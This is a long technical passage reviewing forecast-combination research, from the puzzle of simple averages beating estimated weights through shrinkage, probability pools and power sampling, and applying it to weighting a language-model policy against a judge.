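Clemen's 1989 review of more than 200 studies found that simple averages often beat more refined combinations. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in the next three decades of research.

Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that used only past output growth. Combinations often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, depended least on how well each forecast had recently done.

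Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) ran a similar comparison in *Combining expert forecasts*, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They tried trimmed means, principal components, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. For GDP growth and unemployment, only a few of these methods beat the simple average.

Simple methods also did well in the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 time series. According to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. They also describe a 2021 comparison by Gastinger and others on series from many sources. The best method varied by source, but simple averages improved accuracy the most on average.

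In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) compared estimated weights with a simple average on US forecasts of real GDP from 1968 to 2019. They used all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated weights always fit better on the data used to estimate them, as least squares guarantees. On new data, the simple average did better in about half of the groups, which is roughly a tie. Many groups share members, so they amount to far fewer than 6,648 separate tests.

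### Estimation error

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in weights estimated from small samples. Their clearest case is one where the best weight is exactly 1/2, so estimating it can only make the combined forecast slightly worse than the simple average. They also reexamined an earlier study by Stock and Watson and judged that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance".

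*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) treats the estimated weight as random. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, it adds its variance times D to the variance of the combination. This added term is the V\*/T derived above. If the weight and the forecasts come from the same data, the combination can also be biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased. For example, if the first forecast tends to get a high weight when it lies above the second, the combination will be too high on average.

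Their simulation shows how much each effect matters. They generated series in which every value depends on the previous two, and combined one forecast based on the latest value with another based on the value before it. They estimated each weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. The table gives the variance of the combined error, and its last column gives the break-even point from the formula above.

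| Error variances of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring covariance | Estimated Bates–Granger weights | Break-even T₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 | None |
| 1.19 and 1.30 | 1.165 | 1.165 | 1.202 | 128 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 | 10 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 | 4 |

Equal weights beat the Bates–Granger weights in the first two rows, where the break-even point is above 30 observations, and lose in the last two. The squared bias is negligible throughout, so nearly all of the error added by estimating the weights comes from the extra variance.

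The middle column uses weights inversely proportional to each forecast's error variance, which Smith and Wallis recommend for anyone who does want to estimate weights. If the two error variances are equal and the errors have correlation ρ, ignoring the covariance reduces the error added by estimation from V\*/T to about (1 − ρ)²·V\*/T. In the first row the correlation is 0.73, so the formula predicts 7% as much added error, which matches the simulation. The simpler weights can converge to the wrong value, since the best weight depends on the covariance, but in the last row this adds very little error.

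Wang, Hyndman and colleagues cite later work by Zischke and others showing that, in large samples, all the variability in a combination's measured performance comes from fitting the individual forecasting models, and estimating the weights adds none. This is compatible with the explanation above because V(w) is flat near its minimum. An error in the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the error variance it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The added variance is still 3% to 4% with 30 observations but becomes negligible in large samples.

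### Small gains and changing conditions

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little improvement over equal weights. Elliott and Liao argue that this is usually so for economic forecasts. In the US survey, pairs of forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were always positively correlated, mostly strongly. Elliott and Liao removed the shared shock from these figures by estimating the predictable part of GDP growth with a simple model. If the forecasters knew something that the model left out, some of the remaining correlation reflects shared knowledge rather than shared mistakes.

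Elliott and Liao then drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For seven forecasts, nearly all the possible gains from optimal weights were below 6%, the loss from estimating the weights with 100 past cases. About 90% of the gains were below 3%, the loss with 200 cases.

The simple average's advantage depends heavily on restricting the optimal weights to be non-negative. With that restriction, in Elliott and Liao's simulation of four forecasts and 100 past cases, the simple average had a mean squared error of 1.534 and estimated weights had 1.559. When they let the optimal weights be negative, the error rose to 1.578 for the average and fell to 1.520 for estimated weights. The survey data support the assumptions of similar variances and positive correlations, but neither assumption rules out negative weights when there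 are three or more forecasts.

A simple average can also do poorly when some forecasts nearly duplicate one another. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasts, two with uncorrelated errors and six that were almost copies of each other. The best combination ignored the six copies and had an error of 1.500. The simple average had an error of 1.735, and estimated weights had an error of 1.614. Searching for the best subset to average did better than both, with an error of 1.530, because it had far fewer possibilities to consider.

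All of these calculations assume that the forecasters' relative quality stays the same. Stock and Watson doubt that a theory with this assumption can explain their results. Suppose error variances of 1 and 1.5 switch places after the weights are fitted, so the best weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Keeping the old weight of 0.6 then raises the combined forecast's error variance by 0.2²·2.5 = 0.1 above its minimum, four times the increase from equal weights, and no amount of old data would reduce it. Fitting the weights to a shorter record lets them adapt faster to such changes but makes the estimate noisier.

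### Weak tests and two-step fitting

The puzzle may also be partly due to how researchers compare combinations. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) studied the standard statistical test of whether one combination is more accurate than another. In one simulation, where the best weight was 0.25, the test compared equal weights with an estimated optimal combination. In samples of up to 1,000 observations, half used for fitting and half for evaluation, the test less than half the time detected that equal weights were worse. The results were similar for squared error and the log score.

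The test performs badly because two combinations of the same forecasts have very similar errors. Its critical values are based on a normal distribution, which the test statistic does not follow in this setting. When the two combinations were equally good, the test almost never showed a significant difference, although its nominal error rate was 5%. A study's failure to find a significant advantage for estimated weights is therefore weak evidence that there is none. But this can't explain why the simple average sometimes has the lower measured error, since a weak test doesn't change either combination's average error.

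Frazier and colleagues also attribute the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting each forecasting model separately and then fitting the weights. Fitting a model to perform well alone may not make it most useful in a combination. Fitting the models and weights together avoids this problem, and it eliminated the puzzle in their example with daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. This requires control over the models, so someone combining survey responses can't do it. A developer could train a policy and a judge together, but the judge might then stop being an independent check.

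### Weights for probability forecasts

Much of the theory carries over when the forecasts are probability distributions. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, studies a family of scoring rules that includes squared error and the Brier score but not the log score. For these rules, a linear pool's loss equals the weighted average of its sources' losses minus a term for their disagreement. With two sources, expected Brier losses B₁ and B₂, and an average squared distance D between their distributions, the expected loss of the pool is

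w·B₁ + (1 − w)·B₂ − w·(1 − w)·D

The best weight is therefore 1/2 + (B₂ − B₁)/(2D), if this is between 0 and 1. The Bates–Granger weight has the same form, with error variances in place of Brier losses. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.34 and D is 0.2, the best weight is 0.6, and equal weights raise the expected loss by only 0.1²·0.2 = 0.002. When two sources have the same expected loss, equal weights are optimal however much the sources disagree.

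In 2007, Hall and Mitchell proposed choosing the weights of a linear pool to maximize its average log score on past data. Geweke and Amisano later gave this method, often called the optimal linear pool, a Bayesian justification. The method differs from Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one.

Suppose that on every question one of two forecasters gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. The first forecaster does better on 60% of questions, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. The optimal linear pool gives that forecaster a weight of 2/3 and has an average log score of −0.673, while equal weights score −0.693. After 50 questions, with the first forecaster better on 30, Bayesian model averaging weights that forecaster over the other by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. The combined forecast is then almost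 entirely the first forecaster's, which scores −0.778, worse than the simple average. This happens because the Bayesian calculation wrongly assumes that one of the two forecasters is right about every question.

Optimal weights still need enough data. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report a study by Pauwels and Vasnev in which these weights did poorly in small samples and well in large ones. As a rough rule, each parameter fitted on T questions lowers the expected log score by 1/(2T) if the pool can match the true frequencies. In the example above, the optimal weight gains 0.020 per question, so the gain exceeds the loss from estimating it after about 25 questions.

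Forecasters have studied estimated weights much less for geometric pools. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues note in their review that a family of pools whose weights sum to one, which includes the geometric pool, may be too inflexible to give calibrated forecasts. They also cite case studies in which Baran and Lerch found no substantial difference between linear pools and more elaborate nonlinear ones. Those studies don't settle how to weight a geometric pool when the weights don't have to sum to one.

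For yes/no questions, fitting such a pool by the log score is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the sources' log-odds. The same rule for the loss from estimation error then applies, and the losses that Tammet and colleagues measured indicate the possible gains. An equally weighted geometric pool of calibrated, independent sources lost 0.070 bits per question. Fitting a common scale would remove this loss but add about 0.72/T bits through estimation error, so it would improve the pool after about ten questions. When the sources had opposite distortions, the best common weight lost 0.1 bits, and fitting a second weight would improve the pool after about seven questions. The approximation is rough for so few questions, but the gains are clearly much larger than those in the economic examples.

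### Shrinking toward equal weights

There is no need to choose between equal weights and fully estimated ones. A forecaster can move only part of the way from 1/2 to the estimate ŵ, using the weight 1/2 + s·(ŵ − 1/2), where s is between 0 and 1. This has two costs: moving too little leaves part of the error of equal weights, and moving further admits more estimation error. The expected extra squared error is

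(1 − s)²·(w\* − 1/2)²·D + s²·V\*/T

The expected extra error is smallest when s = T/(T + T₀), where T₀ is the break-even number of cases. If the error variances are 1 and 1.5 and there are 24 past cases, the forecaster should move halfway from equal weights to the estimated weights. The expected extra error is then 0.0125, half of what it would be with either equal weights or the full estimate. With 240 cases, s rises to 0.91.

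T₀ is difficult to use because it depends on the same unknown variances as the best weight. Bayesian methods address this with a prior centered on equal weights, which matters less as data accumulate. Diebold and Shin first drop some forecasts, then shrink the weights of the rest toward equality.

Shrinking the weights too much also hurts accuracy. In the first of Elliott and Liao's simulations with four forecasts, their shrinkage method matched the simple average, with an error of 1.534. In the version with negative optimal weights and seven forecasts, its error was 1.464, almost the same as the average's 1.469, while unshrunk weights had an error of 1.398. A method that suits forecasters of similar quality can therefore miss most of the available improvement when the best weights are far from equal.

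### When estimated weights win

In the bottom rows of the table from Claeskens and colleagues, which show the simplest case for estimation, one forecast's error variance was more than twice the other's. Estimated weights reduced the combined error variance by about 15%, even with only 30 observations.

Another way to make estimation worthwhile is to learn the weights from many series at once. The second-best entry in the M4 competition combined nine standard forecasting models. It used 42 features of each series, computed from its past values, to predict which weights would work best. It learned a single relation between features and weights from the whole collection, so it did not have to estimate a short series' weights from that series alone.

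Li, Kang and Li (2021) apply a similar idea to probability forecasts in *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features*. Their weights change as the features of a series change, and they fit the relation by maximizing the past log score, with a prior that keeps the coefficients moderate. The method beat the benchmarks on stock-market data and series from an earlier forecasting competition, and automatically selecting the relevant features improved it further. Such methods can adapt to changing conditions without discarding old data, as long as the relation between features and weights remains stable.

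### What carries over to a policy and a judge

An economist who distrusts estimated weights can always use a simple average, but a developer combining a policy with a judge can't, because equal weights are undefined until the judge's score has a unit, and finding that unit requires labeled cases. Even then, equal weights could be 1/2 and 1/2 or 1 and 1, so the overall scale is still undetermined. The closest equivalent of the simple average is a pool with equal weights on the converted scores and one fitted scale.

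A policy and a judge may also differ in quality far more than rival economic forecasts do, since a judge can be anything from a nearly perfect proof checker to a useless format checker. In the earlier example of a policy with variance 1 and an uncorrelated judge with variance 4, the break-even formula gives T₀ = 1.8. The approximation is inaccurate for values this small, but a handful of labeled cases should be enough to justify unequal weights. The economic evidence for equal weights therefore applies mainly to sources of similar quality, such as several reward models trained in the same way. If most of those models are near-copies, even a simple average gives too much weight to the errors they share.

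Developers can often collect more data than economists, who get new figures only once a quarter, but the number of labels can overstate how much information they provide. Hou's 32 answers to each of 512 problems, for example, total 16,384, but answers to the same problem tend to share errors. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 32 answers to one problem provide as much information as about two independent answers, and the full set provides as much as about 1,000. A developer who fits separate weights for mathematics, safety and programming has even less information for each.

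Small tests also make it hard to tell which weights are better. Two choices of weights usually lead to the same answer on most questions. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions, and their true accuracies differ by one percentage point. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of the measured difference is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the true difference. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 4,000 questions.

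The largest difference from economic forecasting is that the weights change the answers they are applied to. A forecaster's choice of weights doesn't affect next quarter's growth, so past errors remain a reasonable guide unless conditions change. Once the judge's weight rises, labeled answers from the starting policy come from the wrong distribution, and collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting the resulting bias.

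Reweighting can in principle make the labeled answers match the new target, but it greatly reduces precision. In the earlier example with a rare exploit, 10,000 labeled answers from the policy would give about as much precision as 2,900 answers from the target with a judge weight of 0.53. With a judge weight of 1, they would give only as much as about 31, because about ten labeled exploits would carry more than half of the total weight in the reweighted sample. Labeling answers drawn from the new target would restore the precision, but fitting the policy and judge weights to those labels would change the target again.

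## Fitting the weights of a policy and a judge to data

A developer with a set of questions and their correct answers can choose the policy weight a and judge weight b that give those answers the highest probability. For yes/no questions, this is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome from several measurements.

### Regression on two log-odds

Let ℓ₁ be the policy's log-odds for "yes" and ℓ₂ the judge's. If the judge gives only scores, ℓ₂ is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The pool's log-odds for "yes" are

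aℓ₁ + bℓ₂

Logistic regression treats the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the weights with the highest total log score. The judge's scores can be in any unit, because doubling them all would halve their fitted weight b and leave the pool unchanged.

Most logistic regressions also add a constant, the intercept, to the log-odds of every case. The pool has no intercept, which is a mistake if both sources include the same uneven prior. In the earlier rain example, both forecasters started from a 10% chance of rain, and removing the extra copy of that prior adds log(9), or 2.20, to the pooled log-odds. Without an intercept, the fitted a and b would shift to compensate for the missing 2.20. The intercept should be zero when "yes" and "no" are interchangeable, for example when half the questions ask whether a claim is true and half whether it is false.

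With more than two candidate answers, the pool gives answer y the probability

exp( a·log p(y) + b·r(y) ) / Σ exp( a·log p(z) + b·r(z) )

where the sum runs over all candidates z. Economists call this model a conditional logit and use it to study choices such as how people travel to work. If y\* is the correct answer, the log score on one question is

a·log p(y\*) + b·r(y\*) − log Σ exp( a·log p(z) + b·r(z) )

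The first two terms are linear in the weights. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so subtracting it makes the whole expression concave. The sum over many questions is therefore also concave. It has no local maximum below the global one, so any method that keeps moving uphill approaches the best value.

The slope with respect to b is the correct answer's score minus the average score under the target. In the running example with a = b = 1, the target's average score is 1.06. If B is correct, the slope is 1 − 1.06 = −0.06, so a slightly smaller judge weight would fit this question better. If C is correct, the slope is 0.94. At the best weights, these slopes sum to zero across the labeled questions.

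The log score doesn't always have a maximum at finite weights. If some pair of weights ranks the correct answer first on every labeled question, scaling both weights up always improves the score. This happens with a perfect verifier, and it can happen by chance when there are few questions.

### How precisely the data determine the weights

The curvature of the log score at its peak shows how uncertain the fitted weights are. For T yes/no questions, the standard error of the judge weight is approximately

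1 / √( T · m · (1 − ρ²) )

Here m is the average of P(1 − P)·ℓ₂² over the questions, where P is the pool's probability for "yes", so questions on which the pool is nearly certain contribute little. The number ρ is a correlation between the two sources' log-odds. It weights each question by P(1 − P) and doesn't subtract the means, because the regression has no intercept.

Suppose there are 200 labeled questions and m is 0.2 for each source. The standard errors are then:

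| ρ | Each weight | Sum a + b | Difference a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 2.24 |

If the policy and the judge are nearly copies of each other, the data determine the sum of their weights, a + b, well but barely determine how to divide it between them. With a correlation of 0.99, on a question where both have log-odds of 2, the pooled log-odds are 2(a + b) and their standard error is still only about 0.3. At the same correlation, on a question where the policy has log-odds of 2 and the judge has −2, the pooled log-odds are 2(a − b), with a standard error of 4.5.

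The second kind of question is rare in the labeled sample, so the fit can look good despite this uncertainty. But a large judge weight favors replies that the judge scores highly and to which the policy assigns low probability. The labels therefore provide the least evidence about the weights where a large judge weight would change the output most.

### Maximizing the gold reward instead

If a developer cares only about how often the system's output is correct, the natural objective is the expected gold reward, which for right-or-wrong questions is the average probability of the correct answer. Maximizing this objective can lead to very different weights.

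Suppose a policy gives its preferred answer log-odds of 1 on each of four questions and is right on three. The log score is highest when the pool is calibrated, giving the preferred answer a probability of 0.75, which requires a = log(3) ≈ 1.10. Sampling from that pool is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Raising a further always increases the expected gold reward, which approaches 75% as a goes to infinity and the pool puts all its probability on the preferred answer.

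Wang and colleagues describe the same divergence and add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to prevent it. The expected gold reward is also not concave in general, so a search can stop at a local peak. The advantage of using this reward is that it concentrates on questions where changing the weights could change the output. If the pool has the wrong form, the log score may give a worse ratio b/a because it also counts probability errors that don't affect which answer ranks first.

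### Error minus disagreement

For geometric pools with weights that sum to one, there is a method that needs labels for only part of the calculation. It comes from Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, a 1997 paper on combining neural networks. Let t be the true distribution of answers and π the geometric pool with weight w on the policy p and 1 − w on the judge's distribution q. Heskes proves that

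KL(t‖π) = w·KL(t‖p) + (1 − w)·KL(t‖q) − A

The term A, which he calls the ambiguity, is the weighted average divergence of the pool from its sources, w·KL(π‖p) + (1 − w)·KL(π‖q). In the running example with equal weights it is 0.27, the same as the guaranteed profit under the log score. The pool's error is the sources' average error minus the ambiguity. The ambiguity depends only on the weight and the distributions, so we can calculate it without knowing any correct answers.

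The ambiguity depends on w in a complicated way. If the sources are fairly similar, it is close to

½ · w(1 − w) · J, where J = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

In the running example J is 2.05 and the approximation gives 0.26 instead of 0.27. The pool's error is then quadratic in w, and the best weight for the policy is

w = 1/2 + (L₂ − L₁)/J

where L₁ and L₂ are the policy's and the judge's average log losses (a log loss is a log score with its sign reversed). This has the same form as the Bates–Granger weight. If the judge's average loss is 0.2 higher than the policy's, the policy should get a weight of 0.60.

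Only L₂ − L₁ requires labels, since J can be estimated from any number of unlabeled questions. If the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions, 200 labeled questions give the weight a standard error of about 0.05. The estimate is this precise partly because the method fixes the sum of the weights in advance, which also means it can't correct a judge whose scores are on the wrong scale.

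With many networks, Heskes finds the weights by quadratic programming, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. The solution usually gives many networks zero weight and can depend too strongly on the estimated errors. He therefore draws about 20 plausible sets of error estimates, solves the problem for each and averages the weights. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* proposes a more recent method that also uses divergences. This method matched or beat standard methods of weighting models, especially in small samples.

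The decomposition applies only to geometric pools. As *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) points out, it doesn't cover majority votes, averages of class probabilities, or other ways of combining classifiers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the corresponding identity for squared error and simple averages to interpret which AI forecasters contribute most to a team. If removing a model makes the best remaining team much worse, that model contributed a large share of the disagreement.

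### A prior on the weights

Bayesian statisticians can treat the weights as unknown and give them a prior distribution. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) does this for geometric pools with non-negative weights that sum to one. Fitting to data then produces a posterior distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate.

In one example, four experts estimate the chance that a piece of equipment survives a test. Their average estimates are 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%. The equipment then survives nine of ten trials. With a prior that treats the experts alike, the average weights after the trials are 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23. The expert who said 90% gets only slightly more weight than the one who said 70%. A different method, which chooses the weights that make the pooled prior as spread out as possible, gives all the weight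 to the expert who said 70%, because that expert was the least certain.

More trials add little information about the weights. In another example from Carvalho and colleagues, three experts expect success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and half of the trials succeed. The weights remain substantially uncertain even after 10,000 trials. The trials determine the success rate almost exactly, but that rate is only one case on which to compare the experts. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the weights should concentrate on the correct expert in any well-specified, regular model. This can't hold in general with a single unknown rate, because even knowing the rate exactly would test only one forecast from each expert. Collecting thousands of labeled replies to one question would be the same mistake for a policy and a judge, because estimating their weights requires many different questions.

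Uncertainty about the weights doesn't always affect the conclusions. Carvalho and colleagues reanalyzed a model of the bowhead whale population, which pools a prior implied by the model with a direct prior on the number of whales in 1993. The weight on the implied prior had an average of 0.40 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.91, so the data provided almost no information about it. But the conclusions about the whales hardly changed across various fixed weights from 0 to 1.

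The weight mattered more in their analysis of a 1978 influenza outbreak, in which 512 of the 763 boys at an English boarding school fell ill. One prior, based on earlier studies of influenza, put the average number of people each patient infects at about 1.5, and the other was much vaguer. Because this outbreak spread unusually fast, the data raised the vague prior's average weight from 0.5 to 0.77, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.99. The resulting estimate of the infection rate fell between the estimate from equal weights and the estimate from the vague prior alone. Even one case can therefore shift the weights usefully if a source is far enough from the truth, but it can't determine them precisely.

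### Learning the weights as questions arrive

Questions often arrive one at a time, and a system may need to update its weights after learning each answer. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an algorithm that does this for geometric pools. It starts with equal weights and, after each question, uses online mirror descent to move them in the direction that would have reduced the log loss. They measure its regret, its total log loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

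No algorithm can guarantee low regret if an opponent can choose both the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose the algorithm gives one source a weight of at least 1/2, and that source assigns a probability of exp(−T) to what happens, where T is the total number of questions. The pool loses about T/2 on that question. If the other source is right from then on, the algorithm can never make up the loss.

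Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require each source to be calibrated. A calibrated source can still give events tiny probabilities, but such events then happen only that often. The opponent still controls everything else, including how the sources' errors are correlated, and may know the current weights. Under this assumption, expected regret grows no faster than √T·log T, so the average regret per question approaches zero. The same rate holds if the sources are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

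The guarantee is mainly about the long run. For two sources and yes/no questions, the bound on average regret, using the constants from the proof, falls below 0.1 only after about 100 billion questions. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, since the proof covers the worst case and its constants weren't minimized.

The theorem allows the opponent to respond to the weights, so it covers some of the feedback that occurs when a new judge weight changes the replies. But it assumes that the judge remains calibrated on the new replies. A judge that is calibrated on typical replies but overrates the ones that selection favors would violate this assumption on the replies for which the guarantee is needed.

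Regret is also measured only against weights that sum to one. If the sources are calibrated and have independent evidence, a pool with zero regret would therefore still be too cautious.

### Two hundred labeled questions

Wang and colleagues tested fitted weights for language models in 2026. Their algorithm maximizes the expected gold reward as follows:

1. Draw several candidate answers from the policy for each labeled question, and record each candidate's gold reward and its score from every source.
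2. Set all weights to 1 and calculate the probability that the pool would select each candidate.
3. Average the gold reward under these probabilities, and subtract the penalty on large weights.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the result, and repeat for 500 steps without drawing new candidates.

In the first experiment, the policy was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and the questions came from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. A synthetic judge rewarded one answer to each question, and the experimenters controlled how often that answer was correct. They fitted a and b on 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041. Each question had at most five options, so they could calculate the pool's probabilities exactly.

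The policy alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when giving its top answer. The fitted pool generally did better than the policy or the judge alone. The fitted policy weight was close to zero with a very accurate judge and larger with a mediocre one, because the policy's confidence then helped to decide between the options.

When the judge's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing on this benchmark, its fitted weight turned negative. An answer that such a judge favors is less likely than average to be correct, so lowering its probability improved the pool. Wang and colleagues also fixed a at 1 and required b to be at least zero. This amounts to fitting the KL coefficient λ = 1/b and is essentially the HedgeTune method. In that version, the poor judges received zero weight. Two other models of about 4 billion parameters gave similar results.

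The negative weight worked because the judge was wrong at the same controlled rate on the labeled questions and on the test. A real judge's errors depend on the kind of question and may coincide with the policy's errors. A negative weight would then favor answers the judge scores low, even where the judge is right.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and pooled four language models. One model generated up to 200 candidate solutions, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. They compared the results with fixed weights of 1 for every model and with weights from the formula Σ⁻¹μ, using means and covariances that they estimated from the same 200 problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

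| Generating model | Plain sampling | Fitted weights, sampling | Fitted weights, top candidate | Fixed weights, top candidate | Σ⁻¹μ without correlations, top candidate | Full Σ⁻¹μ, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

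Fitted weights clearly beat fixed ones when a weak model, Gemma-3, generated the candidates. They scored 62.8% against 55.5%, with both figures coming from choosing the top candidate. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidates, fixed and fitted weights tied at 84.3%. The fitted weights in that case were 4.7, 6.8, 6.1 and 8.8. These are close to equal apart from their common scale, which doesn't change which answer ranks first. As in the forecast combination puzzle, fitting may add little when the best weights are nearly equal.

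Simpler rules chose the candidate with the highest score from one model or from the unweighted sum of all four. The best of these rules came within 3.4 percentage points of the fitted weights for Gemma-3 and slightly beat them for Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5 without pooling was right 81.5% of the time, more often than any pool in which another model generated the candidates, so choosing a better policy mattered more than choosing better weights.

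The full formula did no better than plain sampling with Gemma-3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an ill-conditioned covariance matrix. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, was about 4,257, compared with less than 100 for the other three. Inverting such a matrix greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ignoring the correlations avoids that inversion and still gave only 47.1%. The formula also assumes that the score differences between correct and incorrect replies follow a normal distribution, which may be a poor approximation here.

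The fitted weights look large because they multiply average log-probabilities per token. With Gemma-3 generating, Phi-3.5's weight was 33.9, which for a reply of 100 tokens raises Phi-3.5's probability for the whole reply to the power 0.34. Gemma-3's own weight was about zero, but its effective exponent was 0.99, because drawing the candidates from Gemma-3 already gave its probability an exponent of 1. In effect, the procedure left the policy weight near 1 and used the other three models as judges. Each judge's exponent is smaller for longer replies, so the result isn't a geometric pool with the same weights for every reply.

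The experiments did not test the hardest cases. No model had more than 7 billion parameters, every question had a checkable answer, and the labeled questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences. ScienceQA also has at most five fixed options per question, so a policy cannot find rare replies that exploit a judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of tasks and leave safety and larger models to later work.

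### Changing the policy's exponent

Power sampling varies the policy weight without using a judge. It samples whole replies in proportion to p(y)^a, with a above 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that this could make a base model's single answers about as accurate as those of the same kind of model after reinforcement learning. Sampling exactly from this distribution is hard, so the method starts with a reply and repeatedly proposes changes to it, accepting or rejecting each one at random in a way that favors likely replies.

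Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the distribution itself explains the improvement. They show that such samplers don't reach it with realistic computation, and that selecting the best of several ordinary samples by a suitable score achieves most of the gains. When they trained a model to match the distribution more closely, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) had more success with training. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, its trained model generated one answer per question and kept 94% of the improvement that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. Because these results disagree, it is hard to recommend a particular exponent for a new model.

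The best exponent also seems to vary by question. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 problems from MATH500. The best single exponent, 2, was on average 13 percentage points less accurate than the best exponent for each problem. An exponent of 4, the usual choice, was 17 points less accurate.

Part of this gap may be noise, because the best of five noisy measurements tends to be too high. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy with 16 replies per random seed. With a single seed and a true accuracy of 50% at every exponent, noise alone would produce a gap of about 15 points. Noise would produce a smaller gap with several seeds, or on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

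Their theory explains why the best exponent should vary. For a single question, let P be the chance that a sampled reply is correct. As with the judge weight, its rate of change as the exponent a increases is a covariance, here between correctness and log p(y). It equals

P(1 − P) · δ

where δ is the average log-probability of correct replies minus that of incorrect ones. A larger exponent therefore helps only while correct replies are, on average, more likely than incorrect ones. The sign of δ can change as a grows. In the limit, everything depends on whether the single most likely reply is correct.

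Suppose a policy expresses the correct answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer in one way with probability 0.4. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. An exponent of 2 lowers this to 43%, and an exponent of 4 lowers it to 16%. A majority vote over many samples would therefore choose the correct answer under ordinary sampling but the wrong one with an exponent of 2. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies how sharpening affects later votes, and modifies the sharpened distribution to keep the variety that voting needs.

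### Setting the weights question by question

The correct answer is unknown when a system is in use, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the effect of sharpening from the agreement among sampled answers. Their method raises the exponent if replies that reach the most common answer also have high log-probabilities. It consistently beat a fixed exponent on mathematics, programming and science questions without additional training. Agreement is an unreliable substitute for correctness when the policy's most common answer is wrong, and the method would then tend to make that answer more likely.

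Some systems use both weights at once. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sample from p(y)^a multiplied by a function of the judge's scores for the partial and complete reply. Their method extends many replies in parallel, duplicates promising ones and revises some of the weaker copies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 87.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 78.4% of MATH500, more than reinforcement learning achieved. These results show that a policy with an adjustable exponent can work well with a judge, but the exponent is a setting of the algorithm and isn't estimated from labeled data.

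Regression can fit weights that vary by question, and the ScienceQA experiment shows why one might want them. Suppose a judge is right 40% of the time on every question and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. With two options, it does worse than random guessing, so its correct weight is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. With four options, it does better than random guessing and rewards each wrong option only 20% of the time, so its correct weight is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. A single weight for all questions would be a compromise between a negative value and a positive one.

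For a judge with accuracy c on questions with k options, the correct weight is

b = log( c/(1 − c) ) + log(k − 1)

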